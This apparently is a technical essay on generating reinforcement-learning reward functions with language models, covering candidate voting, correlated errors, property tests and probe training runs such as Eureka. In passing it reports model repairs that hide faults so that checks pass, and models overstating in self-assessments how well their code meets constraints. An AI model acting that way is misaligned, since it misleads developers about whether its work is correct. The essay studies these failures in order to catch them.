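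CodeT raised an early OpenAI coding model's accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. It assumes that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance and that the model's programs and tests are independent samples. But a model that misreads a task may well make the same error in both.

For newer models, the voting rule seems to matter very little. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, sampled 50 programs per problem from three Gemini models and compared three rules, including a version of MBR-Exec. They found no significant difference between the rules in any of 18 set-ups. The choice of test inputs mattered more. In one experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy was 86–87% when the inputs were only the examples in the problem statement. It rose to 97–98% when a model first listed different kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote several inputs of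 each kind.

A fourth rule discarded every program that crashed on any of the generated inputs, and its accuracy was only 39% to 77%. Some of the inputs were outside the range the task allowed, so a correct program could reasonably fail on them. A correct reward function could fail in the same way if a developer tested it on random states that the environment can never produce.

Selection could improve these models' scores only a little. On HumanEval+, which adds more tests to HumanEval, taking the first program with valid syntax scored 91% to 97%, and the best voting results were 93% to 99%. On MBPP+, another set of Python problems, voting sometimes did slightly worse than taking the first valid program. In one set-up, the three rules scored about 92%, while a single program written at a temperature of zero scored 95%. Jiang and colleagues had sampled the 50 candidates at a temperature of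 0.8, which made them more varied but apparently also worse on average.

The smaller models that Cho and colleagues tested had more room to improve. Cho and colleagues' method uses a solver to search for an input on which two programs differ, rather than relying on a fixed list of inputs. If the solver finds none within a time limit, the method puts the programs in the same group. *ExPairT-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to suggest such an input, then runs both programs to confirm that they differ.

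With ten candidates, Cho and colleagues' method raised average accuracy from 75.4% to 82.6% on HumanEval+ and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. A perfect selector would have reached 87.3% and 70.4%, so the method achieved about 60% of the possible improvement.

However, it first removed programs that failed the example tests in the problem statement. Without that filter, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 on LiveCodeBench, and the number of problems on which most of the largest group was wrong roughly doubled. So roughly half of the improvement came from the few known right answers in the example tests, and the rest came from agreement among programs.

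Voting among candidates suits some generated components better than others. In an environment without randomness, each state and action lead to one correct next state, so correct simulators should agree. Good reward functions can differ, because different ideas can train equally good agents. Voting would then select the idea the model generates most often, which may not be the one that trains the best agent. Voting makes more sense for the factual parts of a reward function, such as which action number means "pick up".

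### When samples make the same mistake

The voting calculation assumes that the votes are independent. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes when they are not:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{X}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

Here N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the correctness of two votes. If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ.

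The same variance would result from a smaller number of independent votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition maths, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of ρ = 0.3, which are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. At the same correlation, a thousand attempts would be equivalent to only about 3.3.

Extra votes can also lower accuracy. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. If each vote had an independent 60% chance of being right on every task, a majority of five would be right 68% of the time. But the majority is right 99% of the time on the first half of the tasks and 16% on the second, which averages 58%. With hundreds of votes, the majority would almost always be right on the first half and wrong on the second.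 *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a more general model of correlated votes and also concludes that some error rate remains even in a very large committee.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

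There are many more ways to be wrong when writing code than when choosing between given answers, but models can still make the same mistakes in code. For example, 104 invented package names appeared in the output of all five of Churilov's models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can discard many correct answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer.

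Prompting the model to use a different approach for each sample may not solve this either. *Model Capability Dominates* assigned different strategies to different attempts, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, and found no benefit. A shared mistake is easier to find with information from outside the model, such as the documentation, a few known outputs or a recording of what the environment did.

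### Merging candidates into new code

In universal self-consistency, a language model itself reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method reached 45.5% accuracy with eight candidate database queries from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Running the queries and voting on the results gave 45.6%, and greedy decoding gave 42.4%.

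In selection, the model picks one candidate and leaves it unchanged. Under the selector prompt in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), for example, the model may not rewrite or merge answers and must return only a candidate's number. If the chosen candidate has already passed a test, that result still applies.

With a summarising prompt, such as the one in LaRe's self-prompting step, the language model writes new code instead of choosing one candidate. The new code can combine a good height factor from one candidate with a good speed factor from another, which selection cannot do. The result depends heavily on the rule for what to keep.

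LaRe instructs the model to include every factor from all five candidates. If a sound factor appears in 60% of the model's functions, the probability that at least one of the five contains it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If a spurious factor appears in 10% of functions, the probability that it ends up in the merged function is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A merge that kept only factors appearing in at least three candidates would include the sound factor 68% of the time and the spurious one less than 1% of the time.

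The difference is larger than it looks, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose the model knows five sound factors and ten spurious ones, with the same probabilities as before. The average contents of the final function would then be:

| Rule | Sound factors (of 5) | Spurious factors (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no merging | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Keep anything found in any of five samples | 4.9 | 4.1 |
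| Keep what at least two samples contain | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Keep what at least three samples contain | 3.4 | 0.1 |

In this example, requiring a factor to appear in two samples gives more sound factors and fewer spurious ones than using a single sample. Keeping every factor finds almost all the sound ones but quadruples the number of spurious ones.

Keeping every factor when merging stabilises coverage, meaning which sound factors are present, but it does not make the function more correct. A sound factor has about an even chance of being present without merging and is almost certain to be present afterwards. The presence of a spurious factor becomes less predictable, because its probability rises from 10% to 41%. With 16 candidates that probability would be 81%, and with enough candidates the function would reliably contain every factor the model ever produces, sound or spurious.

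This can still be a sensible trade if a later stage can ignore bad factors but cannot replace missing ones, as with LaRe's decoder. However, four additional yes-or-no factors can multiply the number of possible combinations by 16, and LaRe's upper bound on regret grows in proportion to that number.

This tradeoff makes much less sense for a reward function that simply adds up its terms, because no later step can filter out a bad one. A developer should at least require each term to appear in several candidates, though this won't remove a misunderstanding that many candidates share. A spurious factor that appears in 60% of the functions survives a three-of-five vote 68% of the time, the same rate as a sound factor that appears equally often.

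These figures hold only if the model follows the merging rule exactly, which it may not, and if a factor's appearance in one candidate does not depend on the other candidates. Qu and colleagues did not include a vote on the factors in their ablation, so it remains unclear which rule would lead to better agents.

Voting on factors also requires deciding when two of them are the same. One candidate may call a factor `height` and another `torso_z`. A program can compare their values on recorded states and treat them as one factor if they always rise and fall together. The winning factors must work together too, since one of them might use a variable that a losing factor's code defined. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar problem in another field by extending majority voting to structured outputs whose parts must satisfy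 constraints.

Another option is to leave the programs as they are and average their outputs. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), generated programs rate how relevant a text is to a topic. Averaging up to three programs improved agreement with language models' ratings, and most of the gain came from adding the second program. For reward functions, the developer would first have to put the rewards on a common scale, or the function with the largest numbers would dominate the average. If one function includes a harmful bonus, averaging reduces the bonus without removing it, so an agent may still learn to exploit it.

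### Choosing the number of candidates

If there is a reliable check, solving the first formula for n gives the number of samples needed to have a good one with probability c:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If each sample passes with probability p, a 95% chance of getting at least one pass takes 14 samples when p is 0.2, but only five when p is 0.5. Since p is unknown at first, a developer can draw about ten samples and see how many pass. If none do, p could still be as high as 0.26, at the 95% confidence level. Drawing more might work, but it makes sense to read the failures first, as they may all come from the same gap in the prompt.

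Without a reliable check, extra samples bring less. The averages over Cho and colleagues' seven models show how the gap between the chosen program and the best available one widens:

| Candidates | HumanEval+, chosen | HumanEval+, perfect choice | LiveCodeBench, chosen | LiveCodeBench, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.8% | 85.3% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 87.3% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
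| 20 | 82.7% | 88.7% | 66.2% | 73.0% |

Going from one candidate to five raised accuracy by five to seven points. Going from ten to twenty barely changed accuracy on HumanEval+ but added 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench.

A model that has to read all the candidates can also handle only a limited number. Universal self-consistency did worse on GSM8K with 16 candidates than with eight, and Chen and colleagues recommend about eight. Their models date from 2023, so newer ones may handle more. A merge that keeps everything is safer with few candidates anyway, because each new one may add a spurious factor.

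Five to ten candidates therefore seem a reasonable starting point for voting, and perhaps three to five for merging. If the only useful check is to train an agent on each candidate, the number will probably depend on the available computing time.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

A method that uses several samples should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of model calls. LaRe needs at least six calls to produce one function, five for the candidates and one for the merge. If it beats a baseline that makes a single call, the improvement could come from merging or just from the extra calls. A fairer baseline would generate six functions and pick one at random from those that run. If merging still did better, the extra calls would be a less likely explanation.

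Comparisons of how much computation these methods use should include all model calls, because some methods make calls beyond those that generate candidates. CodeT needs the model to write tests, which took an average of 11,192 seconds on a graphics processor for all of HumanEval+ in Cho and colleagues' set-up. Their own method made no further model calls and took 1,271 seconds on an ordinary processor to compare ten candidates per problem. The two kinds of processor differ too much for these times to give a direct comparison of speed.

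Researchers can isolate the effect of the selection rule by giving every rule the same candidates. Jiang and colleagues did this for their voting rules, so no rule could score higher just by receiving better programs.

Training runs matter even more, because they take more compute and their results are noisy. Suppose a method trains one agent on each of five equally good functions and reports the best score. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of the five will be an average of 11.6 points above the mean by luck alone. An equally good baseline with only one training run would therefore look much worse. Both methods should get five runs, and the researchers should then train again on each chosen function with new seeds and report only those results.

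## Checking the code by running it and by asking the model

The final function needs checking before an agent trains on it, whether a developer picked one candidate or merged several. Running it takes seconds and provides information that was not available when the language model wrote the code. Asking the model to review the code is just as quick, but the review may rest on the same wrong assumptions as the code.

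### The order of the checks

Starting with the checks that need no sample data saves time. A function that fails any check is repaired and then rechecked from the start.

| Check | A fault it finds | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the text as Python | A missing bracket | An invented package |
| Compare imports and names with an allowed list | `import minigrid_shaping` | `info["door_open"]` |
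| Run the function in a restricted environment | `info["door_open"]`, or column 400 of 376 | Column 40 instead of column 4 |
| Check the shape and values of the output | An infinite reward | A reward with the wrong sign |
| Test properties that must hold | Distance added instead of subtracted | A fault in a property nobody thought of |

Python's `ast` module parses code into a tree without running it. A short script can search the tree for imports, function names and field names, and flag constructions that hide errors, such as `info.get("has_key")`.

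Wang and colleagues run the code on dummy inputs in an environment that contains only a few permitted names. These names have to suit the task. LaRe's function for HumanoidStandup begins by importing NumPy, so it would fail in their environment even though the import is correct. Limiting the names mainly protects against accidents, because Python code can often get around such limits. Running the code in a separate process without network access is safer. That process also needs a time limit, because a function stuck in an endless loop never produces an error.

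Some faults show up only in the output. Suppose a function receives 64 states at once and stores their heights as a plain list of 64 numbers but their torques as a column with 64 rows. Adding the two in NumPy gives a 64×64 table, because NumPy adds every height to every torque. With only one state, the result is one number, which looks right, so the test batch should contain several states.

When code divides an array by zero, NumPy also gives only a warning and returns infinity or "not a number". One such value can ruin all of a neural network's weights in a single training step. LaRe's prompt includes an instruction to avoid dividing by zero, but as Qu and colleagues describe it, pre-verification checks only for errors. A developer who copies the method should therefore also test that values are finite.

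### Tests of what must hold

Ordinary software tests compare a program's output with a known right answer. Nobody knows the right reward for a humanoid that is halfway through standing up, but it is often easy to say how two rewards should compare. A property test checks such a relation. For example, raising the torso while keeping everything else the same should not lower the reward, and turning the whole scene to face another direction should not change it.

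Another useful property is that the reward function must not reward going in circles. In the earlier DoorKey example, circling earned a discounted return of about 1.5 from the bonus of 0.02 for each step forward. An agent that reached the goal in 40 steps would earn a discounted return of at most 1.34, with 0.68 from the goal and 0.66 from bonuses. Running the function on a recording of each episode would have revealed the problem without any training.

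Some reward functions have this property by construction. In potential-based shaping, a developer assigns each state a number Φ, such as 0 before the agent has the key and 1 afterwards, and adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a loop of T steps that ends where it began, all the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s). This is never above zero if Φ is never negative, so circling can't earn anything. Wang and colleagues note that shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, but they did not require it of their generated functions. A developer could ask the model to write only Φ and calculate F in hand-written code. The model might still choose a useless Φ, though.

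### Working through the HumanoidStandup function

The function that Qu and colleagues print for HumanoidStandup passes every check in the table except the last. Its second factor, meant to measure whether the torso is upright, comes down to two lines:

```python
q = np.abs(observation[:, 1:5])
factor = 1 - np.sum(q, axis=1, keepdims=True)
```

The function runs on any numeric input of the right size, because all the columns it reads exist and every denominator is at least 1. It also returns one value per state for each factor, as the prompt requires. But for a robot lying still on the floor with its motors off, the six factors are 0.105, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Five of them are already at their maximum, so only height can improve.

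The fault is in how the second factor treats orientation. The simulator stores the torso's orientation as a unit quaternion, which is a set of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. A turn by an angle θ about an axis with direction $(a_x, a_y, a_z)$ becomes

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; a_x \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; a_y \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2},\; a_z \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

None of the four numbers can exceed 1 in absolute value, so the absolute value of each is at least as large as its square. The absolute values therefore add up to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if a single number is nonzero, so the highest possible score is 0. No turn (1, 0, 0, 0) and a half turn about the x axis (0, 1, 0, 0) both score 0. For a quarter turn about one axis, two of the numbers have an absolute value of 0.707, and the score is 1 − 1.414 = −0.414.

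Whether this matters depends on which pose counts as "no turn". The task comes from Gymnasium, a collection of test environments, and Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page for version 4, the version that Qu and colleagues used, gives the starting state. The torso is at a height of 0.105 with an orientation of 1, 0, 0, 0, and the page explains that the low height means the robot is lying down. Standing up from there takes a quarter turn about a horizontal axis:

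| Pose | Orientation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, as at the start | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Lying, turned over | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Standing | 0.707, 0, 0.707, 0 | −0.414 |
| Upside down, on its head | 0.707, 0, −0.707, 0 | −0.414 |
| Standing, but facing a quarter turn to the side | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

The table is calculated for a body lying along the x axis, but the scores would be the same for the y axis. A standing robot never scores above −0.414, so the factor scores the starting pose higher than any standing pose. It also can't distinguish standing from being upside down. The simulator adds random noise of up to 0.01 to each number at the start, which is far too little to change this.

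The prompt was partly at fault. The version 4 page labels the four numbers x, y, z, w, and so does Qu and colleagues' task description. With those labels, 0, 0, 0, 1 means no turn, so it was reasonable for GPT-4o to call it the ideal. The same labels would make 1, 0, 0, 0 an upside-down torso, as described earlier. But Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup* page for version 5 changes the order to w, x, y, z, which fits the starting state. In that order, the values GPT-4o called ideal describe a robot lying on the floor and facing backwards.

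The version 5 page is also inconsistent, since it gives the starting height as 1.4 but describes the robot as lying on the ground. The surest way to settle such questions is to reset the environment and print the first five numbers. These details matter because, as NVIDIA's *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions*, a page for developers of its robotics software, warns, using the wrong convention causes "silent bugs", where the robot still moves but in the wrong direction or with the wrong orientation.

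Two short property tests would have found the fault:

```python
def orientation(quat):
    obs = np.zeros((1, 376))
    obs[0, 0] = 0.105
    obs[0, 1:5] = quat
    return evaluation_func(obs, np.zeros((1, 17)))[1].item()

s = 0.5 ** 0.5

# facing another way must not change the score
assert np.isclose(orientation([1, 0, 0, 0]), orientation([s, 0, 0, s]))

# standing must score higher than lying
assert orientation([s, 0, s, 0]) > orientation([1, 0, 0, 0])
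```

The height is the same in every call, so only the orientation varies. The first test compares 0 with −0.414 and fails. The second would fail too, because −0.414 is not greater than 0.

The tests differ in how much their author has to know. Someone who trusted the old labels would write 0, 0, 0, 1 for standing and `s, 0, 0, s` for lying. The function scores these at 0 and −0.414, so the second test would pass. The first test would still fail, because a quarter turn to the side changes the score under either order of the labels. So tests that check only whether two scores are equal are often safer than tests that require knowing which pose is better.

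Qu and colleagues do not discuss this fault, and the calculation doesn't show that it harmed their agent. The task's true reward rises with height and falls with effort and contact forces, but has no term for orientation. LaRe's decoder can therefore discount the faulty factor, or even learn to treat a lower value as a good sign. If the reward were instead the sum of the six factors, a robot whose torso rose by one metre would gain 1 for height but lose between 0.41 and 1 for orientation, depending on which way it faced, so in the worst direction it would gain nothing by standing up.

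### Choosing the inputs

An untrained humanoid moves at random and will hardly ever stand, so the random states on which LaRe tests its functions probably include almost no standing poses, though the trained agent will spend much of its time in them. Random tests can also miss errors in code that runs only after a rare event. If a bonus for opening a door contains a misspelled variable and the door opens in one of every 10,000 random steps, a test on 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of missing the error. Training then crashes hours later, when the agent first opens the door.

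A coverage tool, which records the lines that have run, will show whether the samples reached every branch. For branches they missed, a developer can write inputs by hand or take them from a scripted solution. It also makes sense to repeat the checks on states saved from partly trained agents, because these are the states the function will have to score.

Adding more random inputs of the same kind has a limited effect. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that the share of wrong programs detected levelled off below 100% as they added random tests, because the tests tended to find the same faults. They give an approximate ceiling of

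$$1 - (1 - \bar{p})^{1/\bar{\rho}}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average chance that one test exposes a fault and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between tests. With a chance of 20% and a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests would detect only about 89% of wrong programs. A few inputs of a different kind would probably help more than thousands of similar ones.

### Repairing code from error messages

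When the code fails, the error message gives the model new information. Wang and colleagues return the message to the model and allow up to three retries. The prompt should also contain the failing code and the input shapes, because an index error is hard to interpret without them. The new version then has to pass all the checks from the beginning, since a repair can introduce new faults.

LaRe sets no limit on the number of attempts, but a cap is useful. If a quarter of attempts succeed, as in LaRe's combined results, four attempts produce working code 68% of the time, and ten do so 94% of the time. If the code still fails after that, the prompt may be missing something that more retries won't supply. Failures at the cap also belong in the published results. Some of Wang and colleagues' secondary experiments had fewer runs because functions did not pass validation.

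*CODESIM* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2025) uses a cap on revisions differently, to decide when the model should write a new plan. The model writes a plan and then the code, which CODESIM runs on examples with known answers. If an example fails, the model receives the log, traces its code step by step on that input, and revises it. After five failed revisions it writes a new plan, up to a total of five plans for simple problems. With GPT-4o, this method solved 95.1% of HumanEval problems, compared with 90.2% for a single request. The gain is not due to repair alone, because the method also adds planning and makes more model calls.

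A repair can make the code worse by hiding the fault, for example by replacing `info["door_open"]` with `info.get("door_open", False)` or wrapping the line in a `try` block. Either change will pass a loop that checks only whether the code runs. The repair prompt should therefore forbid both, and the parsing step can check that the model complied.

For the orientation factor, there would be no error message unless someone had written a property test. The message from a failed test is useful because it includes the two poses, their scores and the relation that should have held.

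### Asking the model to review its own code

A developer can also ask the model whether its code is right, without giving it any new information. Many papers call this self-correction or self-verification, but LaRe uses "self-verification" differently.

Asking the model to review its own code is worth trying because recognising an error can be easier than avoiding one. The reviewer has the finished code and needs only one example of a wrong result. GPT-4o could have found the fault in its orientation factor by calculating the scores for its "ideal" pose and an upside-down one, which were both 0.

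Models can also judge code reasonably well. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared ways of filtering generated programs for use as training data. Filtering by a language model's judgment worked about as well as a structured set of unit tests and better than a minimal one. But different judge models accepted partly different programs, so the result depends somewhat on the choice of judge.

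But a model that reviews its code and then rewrites it may not improve it. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) summarises research from around 2024 which found that, without outside feedback, self-correction often fails to improve an answer and can make it worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result.

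A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a reviewer objects to 70% of bad functions and 10% of good ones, and that half of all rewritten functions turn out good. If 50 out of 100 functions are good at first, the reviewer sends back 5 good ones and 35 bad ones, and rewriting them raises the number of good functions to 65. If 95 are good at first, the same reviewer sends back 9.5 good ones and 3.5 bad ones on average, and rewriting them lowers the number to 92.

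*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about its own code could be used to decide when it should try again. The signal that agreed best with correctness came from asking the model how likely its answer was to be true, with several samples available. But rewriting code based on such signals lowered accuracy in five of six set-ups, by 3 to 10 percentage points. The paper suggests using the signals only to choose which programs to check by running them, which takes more computation.

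Old benchmarks also leave little room to measure improvement. In *Grading the Graders* (2026), a model solved all 164 HumanEval problems without help, so no review could have raised its score. Other studies use tasks unlike reward code. *Variation in Verification* (2025), for example, covers maths, knowledge and language problems with known answers.

The main weakness of self-review is that the reviewer may start from the same false assumptions as the author. A model that reviews the HumanoidStandup function with the original prompt still has the wrong labels. It may notice that the formula does not use the "ideal" pose and replace it with one that gives the highest score to 0, 0, 0, 1. The new formula would match the comment, but the highest score would go to a robot lying on the floor. A different model would receive the same labels, and different models often make the same errors.

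*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* found that models could state a constraint correctly in their plan and then violate it in the code. Their self-assessments also overstated how well they had complied. If a script can check whether a function meets a requirement, a developer should therefore not rely on the model's statement that it does.

Review works better with specific questions and real outputs. A developer can run the function on a few named poses and show the model the scores, instead of asking whether the function is correct. If the scores are 0 for "lying, as at the start" and −0.414 for "standing", the model can detect that something is wrong even without information about how the simulator orders a quaternion. The pose names have to come from the simulator or from a person, because names based on the faulty labels would hide the problem again.

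### Tests that the model writes

A model can also write its own tests, and CodeT uses such tests to choose between candidate programs. Unlike a written review, a test can be run. But if the model also writes the expected result, the test depends on the same understanding of the task as the code.

Even tests written with more care can miss many errors. According to Ma and colleagues, pass rates fell by 15% when EvalPlus, the project behind HumanEval+, used 80 times as many tests. They also submitted programs by language models that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming practice website. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

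To measure how good model-written tests are, Ma and colleagues collected 1,840 contest problems and an average of about 37 wrong programs per problem, all written by human contestants. They asked three open models, including DeepSeek-V3, to write 50 tests for each problem, with inputs and expected outputs. Few of the tests were valid when checked against a correct program. The tests often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they detected all of the wrong programs for fewer than 10% of the problems.

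The models' own programs passed these tests easily. On problems from the AtCoder contest site, they did much better on their own tests than on the official ones, as you would expect if the code and the tests contain the same misunderstandings. The detection rates may not carry over to reward functions, because the wrong programs came from people, whose errors were more varied than the models'.

On the AtCoder problems, 50 tests written entirely by a model detected every known wrong program for 11.3% of problems. This rose to 23.4% when a known correct program calculated the expected outputs for generated inputs. Ma and colleagues' own method, SAGA, also shows the model correct and incorrect human-written programs and asks it to design inputs around their differences. It detected 90.6% of wrong programs, but all of them for only 32.6% of problems.

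Repair based on self-written tests has mixed results as well. Reflexion, an earlier method, has the model write tests and revise its code when they fail. In Islam and colleagues' comparison, it raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval from 80.1% to 91.0% but lowered the newer GPT-4o's from 90.2% to 87.2%. A wrong test can lead a model to change code that was already correct. CODESIM leaves out self-written tests and uses only the examples supplied with each problem. *Grading the Graders* mentions that Meta's test-writing tool, TestGen-LLM, filters the tests it writes before accepting them.

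More formal methods have the same weakness. A verifier can prove that code meets a specification, a precise statement of what the code should do, but the proof doesn't show that the specification is right. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out that errors in a specification written by the model can change the objective of the code that follows. For instance, a model could prove that its orientation factor is highest at 0, 0, 0, 1.

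It makes sense to let the model suggest unusual inputs and possible properties, but to take the expected results from another source. For a generated simulator, that source can be the real environment. A script records what happens there after each action and checks whether the generated program predicts the same next state. Reward functions have no equivalent source of expected results, so someone who knows the task has to approve each property. Reading a line such as "standing must score higher than lying" takes far less time than reading the function, but the person also has to check that the test uses a real standing pose.

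## Checking the code by training on it

A reward function can pass every check in the last section and still train a useless agent. Those checks run the function on inputs that somebody chose, but a learner moves towards the inputs that earn the most reward. A probe run, a short training run used only to judge the code, shows which inputs the learner reaches.

LaRe has no probe run and relies on its learned decoder to give bad factors little weight. Methods in which the language model writes the reward directly lack that protection, and several of them train an agent on each candidate reward before choosing one.

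### Faults that appear only in training

Suppose a function mistakenly gives a large reward in one out of every 100,000 states. Random tests can easily miss this error, but an agent that trains for millions of steps will probably find such a state and then return to it more and more often.

Code can be faulty even when no single line is wrong, because its effect can depend on a training setting that appears nowhere in it. In one DoorKey run, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a function that gave a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus for holding the key is worth up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 over a very long episode, about as much as reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth at most 0.1, and the function would probably do no harm.

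Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding, because small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing the task. The bonus of 0.02 for each forward step, which taught an agent to walk in circles, is another case. A probe run can catch flooding even if nobody has thought of the loop that causes it, whereas a property test depends on its author thinking of that loop.

In the maze experiments, a probe lasts 500 episodes, a sixth of the 3,000 in a full training run. The program then discards the partly trained agent and keeps only the measurements.

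A probe that is too short can mislead. With 300-episode probes, one of three DoorKey runs failed completely after full training. On KeyCorridor, average final success was 49% with probes of 300 episodes, 40% with 500 and 100% with 800. Three runs per setting are too few to pick the best length, but they suggest that harder tasks need longer probes. Even a long probe measures only early learning, so it can reject a function that starts slowly but would have done well in the end.

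### Eureka

Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method that evaluates reward code by training with it. It is built around an early version of GPT-4, and its prompt contains a description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and the actions.

In Eureka, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions for a task. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains an agent on each working function and scores the agent with a separate task measure, such as the share of attempts in which a robot hand turns a cup far enough. It then puts the best function and its results back into the prompt, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions of that function. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five separate searches per task, for a total of 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 functions.

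Along with the score, Eureka sends the model the value of each term in the function at several points during training, so each function has to return its separate terms as well as their sum. Suppose a term for closeness to the target stays at 0.02 while a penalty for spinning goes from −3 to −9 to −15. The first term isn't guiding the agent and the second is far too large, which the final score alone would not show. When Ma and colleagues left these values out, the average score on a group of tasks from the IsaacGym simulator fell by 28.6%.

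Revising also worked better than generating more first attempts. Two rounds of 16 functions did better than a single round of 32 on both groups of tasks.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its reward functions with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human functions on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and in the detailed results Eureka matched or outperformed the human function on 24.

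The training settings had been tuned for the human-written functions, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but the comparison also favored Eureka because it matched the best function from a large search against a single human-written one.

Many of Eureka's reward functions correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but trained much better agents. A check that compared generated rewards with a human expert's would have rejected some of the best ones.

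### The task measure

An agent can train directly on a trusted task measure if one exists, but the measure often gives too little guidance to learn from, even though it can be good for judging finished behaviour. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a task in which a four-legged "ant" should run as fast as possible. Agents that trained on the measure itself scored 0.14, while agents that trained on a hand-written reward scored 6.75.

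Eureka selects whichever reward functions score well on this measure, so it is only as reliable as the measure. Gao and colleagues print the measures for ten tasks from the two-handed benchmark that Eureka also used. One task is to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. Its measure counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, and it contains no term for water. A search could therefore select a reward function that teaches the robot to hold the kettle near the bucket without pouring.

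Eureka trained a humanoid to run, with speed as the task measure. In a separate version, a person watched the agent and described in words what to change. This agent ran a bit slower but more steadily, and a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

The generated functions can't supply the measure themselves, because one that paid 1,000 at every step would win every comparison.

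Medicine is a hard case because an untrained agent can't practise on patients. *medR* covers three treatments (for sepsis, breathing failure and kidney failure) and judges reward functions on hospital records. One of its scores is the correlation between the total reward a function assigns to a patient's recorded treatment and how the patient fared. GPT-5's sepsis code scored 0.73 for survival and 0.50 for competence on this measure.

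The study also trained policies on reward code that GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, wrote in a single pass, and estimated each policy's value from the records (higher is better):

| Source of the reward | Sepsis | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single pass | −28.7 | −22.0 |
| Qwen3-Max, single pass | −15.2 | −24.1 |
| medR's structured method, with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 |

GPT-5's code did much worse than Qwen3-Max's on sepsis and slightly better on ventilation, though the ventilation intervals overlap. The "volatility" the paper describes in single-pass code is variation between models and between goals, not between repeated samples.

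The scoring method is also questionable. The values in the table come from a reward function generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so generated code is being used to score other generated code. On sepsis, the doctors' own treatment scored −54.5, worse than every trained policy, which is at least as much reason to doubt the scoring as the treatment. On the kidney task, the intervals for all the trained policies overlap. Two rows of that task's other results are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

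### Diagnosing the failure

Eureka needs hundreds of training runs per task. Wang and colleagues tried to get by with three or four, by telling the language model what kind of fault to look for. Their program trains a probe agent on the first function and stops revising if the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. Otherwise it applies fixed rules to the measurements:

| Warning to the model | Condition in the probe run |
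|---|---|
| Possible reward flooding | Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Shaping possibly too weak | Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Success between 10% and 70%, and up by less than 5 points, after more than 1,000 episodes |

A bonus of 0.02 per forward step adds up to 0.5 after 25 steps, so an agent that moves in circles easily triggers the first warning. The third warning can never appear with probes of 500 episodes.

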